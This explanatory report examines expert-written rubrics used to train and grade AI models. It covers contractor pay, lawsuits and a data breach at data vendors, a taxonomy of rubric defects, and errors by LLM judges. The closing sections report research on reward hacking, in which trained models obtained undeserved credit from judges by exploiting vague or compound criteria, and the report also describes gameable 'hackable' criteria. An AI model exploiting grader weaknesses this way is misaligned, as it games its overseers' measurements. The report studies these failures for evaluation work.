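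Few studies directly measure the conditions under which criteria authors work. The closest evidence concerns ordinary crowd workers. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues estimated that about 30% of crowd workers used a language model to summarize a text when nobody had told them not to. Asking them not to, and making it harder by measures such as disabling copy and paste, cut the figure by about half. The summaries written with a model's help were of high quality but unusually similar. The 30% figure doesn't apply to experts writing rubrics, who are a different population with a longer task. Similarity may matter more for rubrics than for summaries, since developers pay experts for criteria that a model would not have produced.

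In a lawsuit against Scale, former worker Steve McKinney claimed that the company gave people too little time to write safety data, including draft responses to questions about self-harm and violence, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Trainers Get Little Time to Create Safety Data, Suit Says* (2024). Scale disputed McKinney's claims, and the parties settled the wage claims before trial.

Vendors could investigate the question with records they already have. When a target drops mid-project, they can compare how often reviewers send back rubrics written before and after the cut, ideally by the same authors.

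### Experts and lower-paid annotators

Lower-paid work continues alongside rubric writing, often at the same companies. Lindsay, an illustrator in her 50s, joined a Mercor project for Meta, tagging the contents of Instagram videos for $21 an hour. More than 5,000 people worked on the project, called Musen, at its peak. *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (Ngo, 2025) reports that Mercor told the workers on November 11, 2025, that Musen was ending because its scope had changed. Mercor then offered them places on a project called Nova at $16 an hour, which Lindsay found was exactly the same job.

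On Nova, Mercor had removed the help channels and the workers' ability to message one another. The new rate was below the minimum wage in California and some other states. A supervisor wrote that Mercor wouldn't actively hire in those states, but that people already on the project could continue at $16. Mercor said some of the reported details were inaccurate but declined to say which, according to Briefly's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*.

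Criteria authors generally earn far more than this and have more say over what they produce, but they are in much the same position when something goes wrong. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* quotes a worker who had earned $20 to $30 on Outlier, Scale's platform, when the company suspended the account for breaking its policy and paid nothing. The Handshake contractors lost more money in a very similar way.

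### The misclassification suits

Vendors generally hire criteria authors as independent contractors. In the United States, contractors have no right to a minimum wage, overtime or unemployment benefits from the company that hires them. Treating workers as contractors when the law would count them as employees is called misclassification.

California has one of the strictest tests. It presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves three things, usually called A, B and C:

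- The worker is free from the company's control, both under the contract and in practice.
- The work is outside the company's usual business.
- The worker has an established, independent business doing the same kind of work.

Even a lawyer with a private practice might not count as an independent contractor when working for Mercor. Mercor's business is selling data such as rubrics, so it would have great difficulty meeting the second condition, and failing one condition is enough. Target times and monitoring software count against a vendor on the first. Mercor might have another defense, because California exempts lawyers from this test when they are practicing law, and courts then apply an older, more flexible one. But writing criteria for a chatbot probably doesn't count as practicing law.

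McKinney's suit against Scale has gone furthest. Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025) reports his claim that Scale promised $25 to $40 an hour, then reduced or refused payment when tasks ran past the time limit. He also alleged that Scale's software took periodic screenshots of workers' computers. Scale has agreed to pay $12.5 million without admitting liability. The settlement covers people who did this work while living in California between December 10, 2020 and February 28, 2026, according to *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline* by King & Siegel, a law firm that represents workers and is looking for clients in such cases. The fund equals about five days of Scale's 2024 revenue and would come to $1,250 per person before legal fees if the class had 10,000 members.

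The plaintiff in the suit against Surge makes similar claims, alleging that the company gained a "major windfall in labor costs" by classifying its annotators as contractors, as Bloomberg Law reports in *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025). *AI Taskers and Trainers*, a page by Clarkson Law Firm, which brought the case, adds a claim for unpaid training time.

Mercor faced three proposed class actions in the six months before Dzieza's article appeared in March 2026. In one, a worker alleges that he learned only after accepting a project that he would have to record himself reading sexually explicit scripts. *White v. Mercor* followed in May. The plaintiff claims that Mercor misclassified more than 30,000 people to avoid payroll taxes and benefits (Koo, 2026, *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*). A month later, Mercor asked the judge to send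 the dispute to arbitration (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*).

| Defendant | Court | Filed | Latest reported step | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | San Francisco Superior Court | December 10, 2024 | Preliminary approval of the $12.5 million settlement | Bloomberg Law, King & Siegel |
| Surge | San Francisco Superior Court | May 20, 2025 | Complaint | Bloomberg Law, Clarkson Law Firm |
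| Mercor (*White*) | US District Court, Northern District of Texas | May 8, 2026 | Mercor's request for arbitration, June 10, 2026 | Koo, Morse |

In arbitration, a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a court, usually for one worker at a time. A contractor who is owed $800 will seldom find a lawyer to take the case alone, so a successful request for arbitration can end a class action in practice. A federal appeals court has also made it harder for workers in California and other western states to escape arbitration agreements as a group, though its decision doesn't bind the Texas court. In *O'Dell v. Aya Healthcare*, which didn't involve AI, it held that a few rulings against a company's arbitration agreement don't cancel the agreement for the company's other employees (CDF Labor Law, *Ninth Circuit Stops Class-Wide Abuse of Adverse Arbitration Decisions*, 2026).

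Handshake's known disputes are mainly about withheld pay. McCormack Law Firm mentions one contractor who had already sued over unpaid wages and another who was eventually paid.

Government agencies can sue without a worker's permission, and arbitration clauses generally don't stop them. The US Department of Labor dropped its investigation of Scale on May 9, 2025, the same day another former worker sued the company, according to Gazetteer SF's *Scale AI gets hit with another labor lawsuit*. Local officials have had more success with other kinds of gig work. The San Francisco City Attorney (2024) announced in December that WorkWhile, which supplies staff to warehouses and kitchens, would pay $1 million and convert its non-delivery workers to employees. Kaufman Dolowich's *The Recorder, "'Hidden Workforce'"* (2026) quotes Kartikey Pradhan, a partner at the firm, who expects suits by AI trainers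 to gain traction in California.

### The Mercor breach

A vendor has to collect a lot of information about people to vet and monitor them. In March 2026 intruders got into Mercor's systems, reportedly through a weakness in LiteLLM, an open-source program that connects software to language models. The intruders may have taken several terabytes of data, according to *Mercor Data Breach*, a page by Hausfeld, one of the law firms suing Mercor.

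Contractors began filing class actions in the federal court for the Northern District of California on April 1. HR Dive counted at least four that month, and Bindley (2026) reported in The Wall Street Journal later in April that there were at least seven. The plaintiff in one, *Gill v. Mercor*, alleges that the breach exposed more than 40,000 people's data (ClaimDepot, *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data*).

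The plaintiffs allege that the material stolen in the breach included recordings of job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers. Losing biometric data is worse for contractors than losing a password, because they can't change their faces. The plaintiffs also accuse Mercor of sharing monitoring data with clients and using recorded interviews to train AI models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*. If the claim about interviews is true, applicants whom Mercor never hired also supplied training data, presumably without pay.

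### Platform-work law in Europe and at the ILO

The European Union's Platform Work Directive covers online work as well as driving and delivery, and it applies to foreign platforms when the worker is in the EU. It covers only companies that use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them, which a vendor that runs Insightful would seem to do. The directive gave member states until December 2, 2026 to change their national laws.

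If the facts indicate that a platform controls a worker, the directive treats the worker as an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Some of its other rules also protect genuinely self-employed workers. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account. The platform must give written reasons for that decision, or for refusing to pay, and the worker can ask for a review. Platforms must also let workers contact one another privately. In the EU, contractors in the same position as those suspended at Handshake would have a right to written reasons, and Mercor would be legally required to provide a private channel for workers on a project like Nova. How much these rules help will depend on how each country enforces them and whether vendors respond by hiring fewer Europeans.

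The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labor standards, decided in June 2025 that its new standard on platform work should be a binding convention with a recommendation, and scheduled the final negotiations for June 2026. An ILO convention binds only the countries that ratify it, and the United States has ratified very few. Mercor says most of its contractors are in the United States, so even a strong convention would probably do little for them.

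### Organizing

The U.S. National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees who form a union, but it excludes independent contractors. Contractors who agree among themselves not to work below a certain rate may even break antitrust law. Workers who win employee status in a misclassification suit may therefore gain the right to organize as well as back pay.

Some raters who checked answers from Google's AI products for the contractor GlobalLogic joined the Alphabet Workers Union. In September 2025, Wired reported that more than 200 people doing this work had lost their jobs during a dispute over pay and working conditions.

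Mercor's contractors have mostly had to rely on Reddit to talk to each other. Company representatives moderate the official Mercor forum and quickly deleted complaints about Nova, so workers set up two forums of their own. They can compare pay there, but confidentiality agreements limit what they can say about the work, and few know who else is on their project.

Glenn Danas, a partner at Clarkson, which is suing several vendors, compares these vendors to Uber and Lyft a decade ago but thinks data workers have less leverage. A driver has to be in the passenger's city, so drivers there can push for local rules, whereas a vendor can recruit somewhere cheaper. This is truer of video tagging than of law. A vendor that needs criteria about New Hampshire's wiretapping statute can't easily get them from abroad, and so few people could write them that they might be able to act together.

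Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, suggests something like a union that would own members' data collectively, so that developers couldn't play one seller off against another. Professionals already have associations that could try this, though those networks have also helped vendors recruit. Mimi found Mercor through a link another screenwriter posted in a Facebook group for the Writers Guild of America, the screenwriters' union.

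## How do errors get into expert-written criteria?

A lawyer with plenty of time and no chatbot can still write a criterion that contains sound legal advice but measures the quality of answers poorly. Suppose the lease rubric includes "Recommends sending the notice by certified mail". A reviewer who practices property law would probably approve this criterion because the advice is sound. But a memo that instead recommends a courier who collects a signature would get no points for it, even though that may protect the tenant just as well.

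In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) draw the same distinction in medicine. Having a physician write a criterion may guarantee that it is clinically correct, but not that it measures well, which requires it to separate good answers from bad ones.

Experts may miss gaps in a rubric even when they read it carefully. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to add a Total column to one sheet of a sales workbook and leave the other sheets unchanged. The rubric has three criteria: the column exists, the sums are right, and no other sheet is modified. One model enters formulas. Another enters the correct totals as fixed values and gets the same score, even though its totals won't update when someone edits a sales figure. A third restyles a header on another sheet, and the LLM judge has to guess whether that counts as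 modifying the sheet. Both gaps are easy to miss in the rubric alone but obvious when the three workbooks are compared.

### Nine kinds of defect

In *RIFT*, Qi, Dickens and colleagues (2026) sort rubric faults into a taxonomy. Most of the team works at the data vendor Snorkel AI, which benefits when customers worry about rubric quality. Three experts first wrote free-form critiques of rubrics, and GPT-5.2 generated candidate categories from the critiques. The experts then revised the categories over four rounds, covering 85 rubrics from five sources, until new rubrics revealed no new kinds of fault.

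The current version has nine defects. The lease question can illustrate all of them.

| Defect | Example |
|---|---|
| Subjective | "Explains the deadline clearly" |
| Ungrounded | "Gives the correct deadline", in a rubric that doesn't say what the deadline is |
| Non-atomic | "States the deadline, the cost of staying on and how to deliver the notice", as a single criterion |
| Missing | No criterion mentions the deadline |
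| Misaligned | "Explains how the landlord can find a new tenant" |
| Rigid | "Recommends certified mail", when other methods also leave proof |
| Redundant | "States the notice deadline" and "Says by what date the tenant must give notice" |
| Hackable | "Cites at least five court decisions", with no check that they are relevant |
| Wrongly weighted | 10 points for clear headings and 2 for the deadline |

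Subjective and ungrounded criteria both produce inconsistent grades, but they need different fixes. Two graders who both know the law can still disagree about what "clearly" means, so the author has to say what a clear explanation contains. Graders agree on what "correct deadline" means but may not know the date, so the author only has to include it in the criterion.

A misaligned criterion measures the wrong thing. In one of the taxonomy's examples, a rubric for a haiku about winter awards points for academic citations. A rigid criterion measures something relevant, but too narrowly.

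An earlier version of the list had eight types of defect. It grouped misaligned and rigid criteria together and had no category for bad weights. It also included "low signal", for rubrics that give nearly the same score to answers of very different quality. The change matters when comparing studies because some published defect rates, including those of Dixit and Hosseini, use the older list.

Using the eight-defect version, Snorkel's annotators labeled 63.2% of human-written rubrics as misaligned or rigid, 52.6% as subjective, 47.4% as missing a criterion, and none as hackable. These percentages are all multiples of one nineteenth, so the sample may have been as small as 19 rubrics. The annotators agreed least on "misaligned or rigid": pairs gave the same verdict 80% of the time, compared with 87% across all the defects.

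### Which criteria are essential?

Vague wording is fairly easy to spot. It is harder to tell whether a criterion deserves its place in the rubric, or its weight. In 1975 the psychologist Charles Lawshe proposed a simple method for employment tests. A panel of specialists rates each item as essential, useful but not essential, or not necessary. If *n* of the *N* panelists call an item essential, its content validity ratio is

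$$\text{CVR} = \frac{n - N/2}{N/2}$$

The ratio is 1 if everyone calls the item essential, 0 if exactly half do, and −1 if nobody does. Suppose five property lawyers review the lease rubric. All five call the deadline essential, which gives (5 − 2.5) / 2.5 = 1. Four call proof of delivery essential, which gives 0.6, and one calls clear headings essential, which gives −0.6.

Small panels can agree by luck. If five panelists each tossed a coin, three or more would say "essential" half the time. Lawshe therefore published minimum values, which require a panel of five to be unanimous. For ten panelists the minimum is 0.62, so an item needs nine votes, since eight give 0.60. *Design and psychometrics of the family caregivers burnout inventory of older adults*, which describes a questionnaire for people who look after sick elderly relatives, used the 0.62 minimum with a panel of ten experts.

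Qi and colleagues apply the ratio to rubrics, but their panel consists of five experts simulated by GPT-5.5. Each expert has a one-line profile, generated from the task before the panel is shown the rubric. For a report on how ambulance crews handled heart attacks, the five were an emergency medical director, a paramedic who reviews cardiac cases, a cardiologist, a compliance officer and a documentation auditor. Because one model plays all five, a unanimous vote is much weaker evidence than the same vote from five human specialists.

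Qi and colleagues treat a criterion as core if its ratio is above 0, so three of the five simulated votes are enough, whereas Lawshe would have required all five. They call a rubric wrongly weighted if an answer can fail a core requirement and still get an implausibly high score.

Their taxonomy shows how badly weights can distort a score, using the example of a memo on whether to freeze a project for external review. The rubric gives 5 points each for the right filename, reporting a certain measurement and clear headings, but only 1 for recommending the freeze. A memo with the wrong recommendation can still score 15 out of 16, or 94%. Qi and colleagues suggest calculating, for any rubric, the highest score an answer can get while completely failing the main requirement. Under the lease rubric from the start, a memo without the deadline can still score 0.50, which the rubric's author might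 decide is too generous.

Weights that favor the details are sometimes justified. If nearly every model gets the main recommendation right, an author who wants to distinguish between models has a reason to put more points on the details. The simulated experts judge only what is essential to the task, so their votes can't show whether an author had such a reason.

Qi and colleagues tested what the ratio can detect by deliberately damaging good rubrics, usually about half of the criteria at a time. When they made criteria hackable, rigid or misaligned, the average ratio fell sharply, and the drop also appeared with a second panel of Claude and Gemini models. But when they deleted criteria, the remaining ones looked as essential as before. Merging criteria raised scores on a related measure of relevance, perhaps because a criterion with three requirements is likely to include one that matters.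 A vendor that paid authors according to the average relevance of their criteria would therefore reward them for merging criteria.

### Five detectors and 1,135 physicians' criteria

Dixit and Hosseini looked for these defects in HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of 525 medical conversations with 1,135 criteria that physicians wrote and vetted. Five language models acted as detectors, using the eight-defect list. A majority of the five flagged:

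- 55.9% of the criteria as misaligned or rigid
- 20.6% as ungrounded
- 16.4% as subjective
- 11.3% as non-atomic

They also judged that 89.1% of the conversations lacked a criterion that the prompt implied.

These rates are uncertain because the detectors often disagreed. Cohen's kappa for pairs of detectors averaged between 0.08 and 0.30, depending on the defect. One detector flagged 11.4% of the criteria as non-atomic and another flagged 29.6%. The share flagged as "hackable" ranged from 1.6% to 41.9%. The same models agreed well when they used the criteria to grade answers, with a kappa of 0.74 to 0.88. Models seem able to apply a criterion consistently even when they can't consistently judge whether it is a good one.

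The 55.9% may also include criteria that are strict for good reason. Under the taxonomy, a criterion is rigid if it is narrower than anything the prompt asks for or reasonably implies. What a prompt implies depends on how much the reader knows. If a woman asks about taking isotretinoin for acne, a physician may require the answer to mention pregnancy, because the drug can cause severe birth defects. A detector that treats this as an extra demand would flag the kind of criterion that developers hire physicians to write. Dixit and Hosseini had no human labels to check the detectors against.

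The high rate of missing criteria is less surprising, because HealthBench Professional has only about two criteria per conversation, far too few to cover everything relevant to a medical question.

People who check rubrics have reported far fewer problems. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, had two human auditors review the rubrics for each of 180 tasks. The remaining problems were a few borderline cases, mostly unclear rules for partial credit. For *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), psychologists reviewed a sample of 60 rubrics, and an expert audit rated 98.4% of the items atomic. But both teams were checking their own benchmarks, and Agent-ValueBench's experts saw the rubrics after the team had revised them. The physicians' true defect rate could be well below 55.9%, but these audits don't establish that.

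### Splitting a criterion and grading again

A defect that looks serious in an audit might not affect the scores. Dixit and Hosseini tested whether bundled criteria do, using a method they call split-and-regrade. They replace a criterion worth *P* points that lists *N* conditions with *N* separate criteria worth *P/N* points each. The same judge then regrades the same answers, so any systematic change in scores should come from the rubric's structure.

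If a 6-point criterion lists three conditions, the effect of splitting it depends on whether it requires all of them or at least one.

| Conditions met | "At least one of" before the split | "All of" before the split | Either kind after the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

An answer that meets one condition of an "at least one of" criterion earns 6 points before the split and 2 after it. Splitting therefore lowers scores for these criteria, while it raises them for "all of" criteria. This difference helps distinguish the effect of splitting from that of a judge who became stricter between the two rounds, which would have lowered both kinds of score.

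As predicted, splitting the two kinds of bundled criteria moved scores in opposite directions. In conversations with an "at least one of" criterion, splitting lowered the average score by 8.4 points out of 100 when Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite graded its own answers, and by 15.9 points when GPT-5.4 graded the same answers. In conversations with "all of" criteria, splitting raised scores by 18.9 points. The changes were smaller across the whole benchmark because many conversations had no bundled criteria.

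Dixit and Hosseini then compared six models under two common judges, with all the bundles split. Scores fell by 0.6 to 2.9 points, and the ranking of the models didn't change under either judge. When the researchers added a seventh model and used only the conversations it had answered, two models 0.3 points apart changed places under one judge. Bundling therefore seems to matter little for choosing the best of several models, unless they are nearly tied. It matters more to a hospital that wants a model to score at least 50% before using it.

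Splitting has the opposite effect on penalties. If an answer loses 6 points for making any one of three errors, splitting the penalty into three equal parts reduces the loss for a single error to 2 points. In MentalHealthBench, a benchmark of mental health conversations, 53% of the "at least one of" criteria are penalties, compared with 11% in HealthBench Professional. Splitting these criteria in MentalHealthBench raised most models' scores slightly. In LiveMedBench, a third medical benchmark, splitting changed scores by less than one point.

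The experiment doesn't show which score is right, as Dixit and Hosseini acknowledge. Their advice to write bundled requirements as separate criteria makes sense when an answer should contain all of them, but is bad advice when the requirements are alternatives. If any one of three drugs would suit a patient, splitting the criterion would mean an answer had to recommend all three for full marks. The lawyer's certified mail criterion would benefit from bundling more alternatives: "Recommends certified mail, a courier who collects a signature, or another method that leaves proof of receipt."

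### Errors that nobody wrote a criterion for

A rubric can cover everything the prompt asks for and still miss a dangerous mistake. Farrow, Li and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested this in *When Rubrics Fail* (2026). They took medical answers from OpenAI's o3 model and had another model insert one clinical error into each, leaving the rest unchanged. A judge then graded both versions with the benchmark's own rubric. In one illustration, a dose a hundred times too high makes no real difference to the score.

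Twelve reviewers, most of them doctors or medical students, examined 117 of the pairs. They said in about 80% of their reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Yet the most common result on all three benchmarks was a tie between the two versions.

Farrow and colleagues also measured how often the original answer outscored the damaged one, counting a tie as half a win. A rubric that always detected the error would score 1, and one that never did would score 0.5. HealthBench scored 0.599, the best of the three, and HealthBench Professional was close to 0.5.

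The rubrics did best on errors that a physician would expect, such as telling a patient to wait when the symptoms need urgent attention. They did badly on wrong doses and thresholds, though the reviewers strongly agreed that these matter. An author can write the correct dose into a criterion if the drug is an obvious part of the answer. But a model may mention a second drug the author never thought of and get its dose wrong. The errors were artificial, so the study doesn't show how often real answers contain mistakes like these.

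### A rubric that rewards what models find easy

Criteria can also be clear, relevant and easy to apply, and still add up to a misleading score. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) analyzes a small Korean study in which three university students of Korean language and literature graded six essays by schoolchildren and 24 by language models. They used a 100-point rubric with 16 criteria. The models' essays averaged 71.79 points and the children's 53.44.

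Since the total is a sum, each criterion's contribution to the gap is the models' average minus the children's average on that criterion.

| Criterion (maximum points) | Children | Models | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and standard usage (10) | 5.28 | 10.00 | +4.72 |
| Suitably formal style (5) | 1.39 | 4.86 | +3.47 |
| Natural Korean phrasing (5) | 3.89 | 2.71 | −1.18 |
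| Creative content (10) | 4.44 | 1.39 | −3.06 |
| The other 12 criteria (70) | 38.44 | 52.83 | +14.39 |

Spelling and formal style account for 8.19 points, or 44.7%, of the gap between the models' scores and the schoolchildren's. The models got full marks for spelling in all 72 ratings and for style in 70. Both criteria belong in formal writing, but language models hardly ever misspell a word, so a rubric that puts 15 points on spelling and formal style gives them a large advantage over schoolchildren. The graders adapted their rubric from a national framework that gives expression 10 of its 45 points, and raised expression to 50 out of 100.

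Those two criteria exaggerated the models' lead, but without them the models would still have earned about 67% of the remaining points and the children about 55%. The models did better on evidence and paragraph structure, for example.

The rubric also had no criterion for writing level, although researchers had told the models to write the original essays at an elementary, middle or high school level. A model that spelled faultlessly while imitating a ten-year-old therefore got full marks for spelling, with no deduction for the poor imitation.

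The children's advantage in creativity is much less certain than the models' advantage in spelling. The graders disagreed about creativity, and on natural phrasing one rated every model above the children while another rated every model below them. Because spelling errors are easier to count than originality is to define, a rubric that favors reliable criteria will tend to favor the qualities models already have. Park and Han also had only two children's essays per school level, and the models, including GPT-4o, are old. The graders had helped write the rubric after learning which essays in an earlier set came from models.

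### Where the defects come from

Studies of rubric defects mostly count the defects and seldom trace a bad criterion to the decision that produced it. But the type of defect often suggests a likely source.

Rigid criteria probably come mainly from the author's own habits. For example, a lawyer who always uses certified mail writes a criterion that requires it. Writing a reference answer first can reinforce the habit, because the author can easily turn features of that one answer into requirements. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) reports that working code scored higher when it resembled the reference solution than when it solved the problem differently. Overly specific criteria could explain this difference, but the result doesn't prove that they caused it.

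The reference can also be wrong. Hasanbeig and colleagues used spreadsheets from three families of models to find and repair faulty rubrics. AI agents audited 19 repairs and found that the reference spreadsheet was wrong in 11 cases. They also judged that four of the repairs had made the rubric worse. Some repairs had changed a rubric to accept a mistake that all three models made.

Subjective and ungrounded criteria are more likely to come from tacit knowledge. When criteria are vague, graders may interpret them inconsistently or rely on their overall impression instead. Dhole and colleagues attribute this observation to education research from 1997.

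Experts can write misaligned criteria when they misread the prompt or make a wrong assumption about the facts, such as which state a tenant lives in. Criteria can also become misaligned when a client changes the task halfway through a project and nobody removes the criteria for the old task.

Guidelines can cause several defects, including some they are supposed to prevent. A rule that every criterion must be objective discourages words like "clearly", but the easiest objective things to write down are counts and exact forms. The author may replace "cites good authority" with "cites at least five court decisions", which is objective but can be gamed. ClinConsensus required exactly 30 criteria per case, so a physician with 24 good ones would have been tempted to repeat some, and one with 36 to merge or drop some. Its rule that all criteria count equally could also produce bad weights, regardless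 of the physician's judgment. In HealthBench Professional, the bundled criteria keep repeating two phrases, "at least one of the following" and "all of the following", which suggests a shared template more than many physicians independently choosing to bundle.

Experts who set the weights themselves may choose them one at a time, without checking what total score a bad answer could get. Time pressure makes this more likely. It also encourages experts to combine several requirements in one criterion and to write facts from memory.

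Review should catch many of these problems, depending on how it is done. *FinProBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial work, puts its rubrics through several checks. Every explicit requirement in the prompt must have a criterion, which catches the most obvious omissions. Evaluators use the rubric to score work whose quality is already known to vary, which can expose criteria that don't distinguish good work from bad. Two evaluators also score the same work independently, and the team rewrites or removes the criteria they disagree on, many of which will be subjective.

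Another of its checks is whether each criterion can be verified against the reference. This helps catch criteria that have no basis in the reference, but a rigid criterion copied from it will still pass. A second property lawyer may also miss that the criterion is too rigid if both lawyers learned to use certified mail. To notice the problem, the reviewer needs a good answer that takes a different approach.

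Reviewers also have to check whether the criterion or the judge is at fault. In one coding task in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, four models made the same effective change to a default setting and nothing else. Three scored 0.76 and the fourth scored 0.24. Rewriting the criteria because of that low score could have damaged a rubric that had produced consistent scores for the other three.

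Some criteria are correct at first and become wrong later, for example when a legislature lengthens a notice period or a new guideline replaces a recommended drug. The judge also goes out of date. When Farrow and colleagues added a criterion against fabricated evidence, the judge caught about 91% of the invented studies, but it also flagged many real ones, especially those published after its training data ended. An answer could therefore lose points for citing a new clinical trial. Recording the date and legal or medical source of each criterion would let a reviewer find the ones that need checking when the law or the evidence changes.

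## How does a wrong criterion differ from a wrong label?

Suppose 11 property lawyers compare two lease memos, and each has a 30% chance of preferring the worse one. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will prefer the worse memo only about 8% of the time. If one of them writes a rubric instead, with the same 30% chance of favoring the worse memo, the others can't outvote a mistake, and the LLM judge repeats it each time it grades an answer.

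### How many labels it takes

*Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) gives a general limit on how often a majority goes wrong. If *n* people vote on which of two labels is right, and their average error rate is η, then

$$P(\text{majority is wrong}) \le 2e^{-n(1-2\eta)^2/2}$$

If each labeler has an error rate of 30%, the chance that the majority is wrong is at most about 3.7% with 50 labelers and 0.07% with 100. This limit is far above the true chance for small groups (83% versus 8% for the 11 lawyers), but it shows how quickly extra labels reduce the error.

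The formula assumes that the labelers make their mistakes independently and are wrong less than half the time on average. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) gives a similar condition for a choice among *L* labels. As the crowd grows, the majority vote converges on the right label if average accuracy is above 1/*L*. Both results also assume that one label is right, which isn't true of every pair of memos. A reward model gets much of the same benefit without 100 labels for each pair, because it pools labels from many similar pairs.

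### One mistaken criterion and two memos

The lease rubric has three positive criteria, with weights of 10, 6 and 4. Memo A gives the deadline and explains what the tenant owes for staying on. Memo B gives the deadline and recommends certified mail, which leaves proof of receipt. The lawyer then adds a fourth criterion worth 5 points, "States that the notice is valid only if sent by certified mail". That criterion is wrong because the lease accepts any delivery that leaves proof of receipt. Memo B makes the same mistake.

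| | Memo A | Memo B |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline (10) | 10 | 10 |
| Cost of staying on (6) | 6 | 0 |
| Delivery with proof (4) | 0 | 4 |
| **Score on the sound criteria** | 16 / 20 = 0.80 | 14 / 20 = 0.70 |
| Mistaken criterion (5) | 0 | 5 |
| **Score with the mistake included** | 16 / 25 = 0.64 | 19 / 25 = 0.76 |

In a training batch of just these two memos, A's score was 0.05 above the average and is now 0.06 below it, so training favors the worse memo and its false statement about certified mail. Memo A led by only 2 points, so a smaller weight would also have reversed the order, as long as it was above 2.

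Grading the memos again doesn't help. Suppose the judge grades memo A *m* times, each time with a random error of variance σ², and the mistaken criterion shifts the score by *b*. The average of the *m* scores then has a mean squared error of

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{m}$$

Here *b* is −0.16. If the random errors have a standard deviation of 0.10, the typical error is 0.19 with one grading and 0.16 with a hundred, and more gradings can't bring it below 0.16.

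Mistakes by different authors can still cancel out. A model trained on a thousand lease questions learns from rubrics by many lawyers, most of whom won't be wrong about certified mail. But this depends on how many authors reached their opinions independently, not on how many answers the judge graded. Eighty answers graded with one rubric reflect one author's opinion, perhaps corrected by a reviewer. If all the lawyers took the mistaken rule from the same vendor guideline, even a thousand rubrics would contain the same mistake.

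### Mistakes that labelers share

So far this comparison has been too kind to labels, because labelers aren't fully independent either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures how much their shared mistakes cost. If *k* labelers' errors have an average correlation of ρ, their votes are worth only as much as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. On three sets of language questions, most of them about whether one sentence follows from another, ten people's labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent labels. Those figures imply a correlation of 0.08 to 0.16. At that level, even an unlimited number of labels would never be worth more than about 6 to 12 independent ones. Part of the correlation presumably exists because some questions are hard for everybody.

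A shared preference for longer answers does more damage than this, because it can push the error rate above one half. In JudgmentBench, lawyers picked the supposedly better answer only 43.7% of the time when the researchers had made the weaker one longer. If each of 17 lawyers independently chose at that rate, the majority would pick the better answer about 30% of the time. With 101 lawyers, that falls to about 10%. These figures assume that the shorter answer really was better. A reward model trained on such labels would also learn to score longer answers higher.

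A wrong criterion therefore acts like a bias that every labeler shares, except that one person can create it in an afternoon.

### When the judge misreads a sound criterion

A lawyer can write a correct criterion and still get wrong scores, because the LLM judge that applies it can misread it. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of these misreadings in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They work at Scale AI, but their results don't make its rubrics look good.

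The researchers trained small Qwen models on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. At regular intervals, they looked for criteria that the judge had just begun to mark as met. They counted the credit as wrong if GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all disagreed with the judge. They found 53,447 wrong credits and had GPT-5.4 describe the error in each. The shares below come from their study, but the lease examples do not.

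| What the judge did | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Credited a compound criterion that the answer only partly met | 36.0% | "States the deadline and who must receive the notice" passes a memo that gives only the deadline |
| Credited something the answer implied or left out | 34.6% | "Explains what the tenant owes for staying on" passes a memo that only warns the tenant to leave on time |
| Accepted a related idea or the general topic | 29.4% | "Recommends a delivery method that leaves proof of receipt" passes a memo that says to send the notice early |

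GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions, so a better judge makes fewer errors of each type. Criterion writers could probably prevent many errors in the largest group by limiting each criterion to one requirement, so that a judge can't give full credit for meeting only part of a criterion.

This breakdown covers only undeserved credit, but judges can also be too strict. In a separate check on medical answers, which used the panel's majority as the reference, GPT-4o-mini gave undeserved credit in 10.3% of its verdicts and withheld deserved credit in 6.8%. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 4.8% and 3.2%. Both judges were lenient more often than strict, unlike GPT-5.1 on ClinConsensus. The panel is also made up of models, so it may share the judges' misreadings. Kohli found that nine models from seven families were worth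 only about two independent votes, and that when all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of questions. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) likewise finds that ten judges are worth about 3.5 independent votes. At the correlation Kohli measured, Mahmoud's panel of three would be worth about 1.7.

Some misreadings are unrelated to the subject matter. Under one HealthBench criterion, an answer passes only if it does *not* ask the user follow-up questions. In a preliminary check by Han and Kim, two judges passed a reply that contained only follow-up questions. One of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, correctly explained that the reply failed but then recorded the criterion as met. A judge that confuses the two meanings of "met" in this way could repeat the error every time it applies the criterion.

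### What training does with the errors

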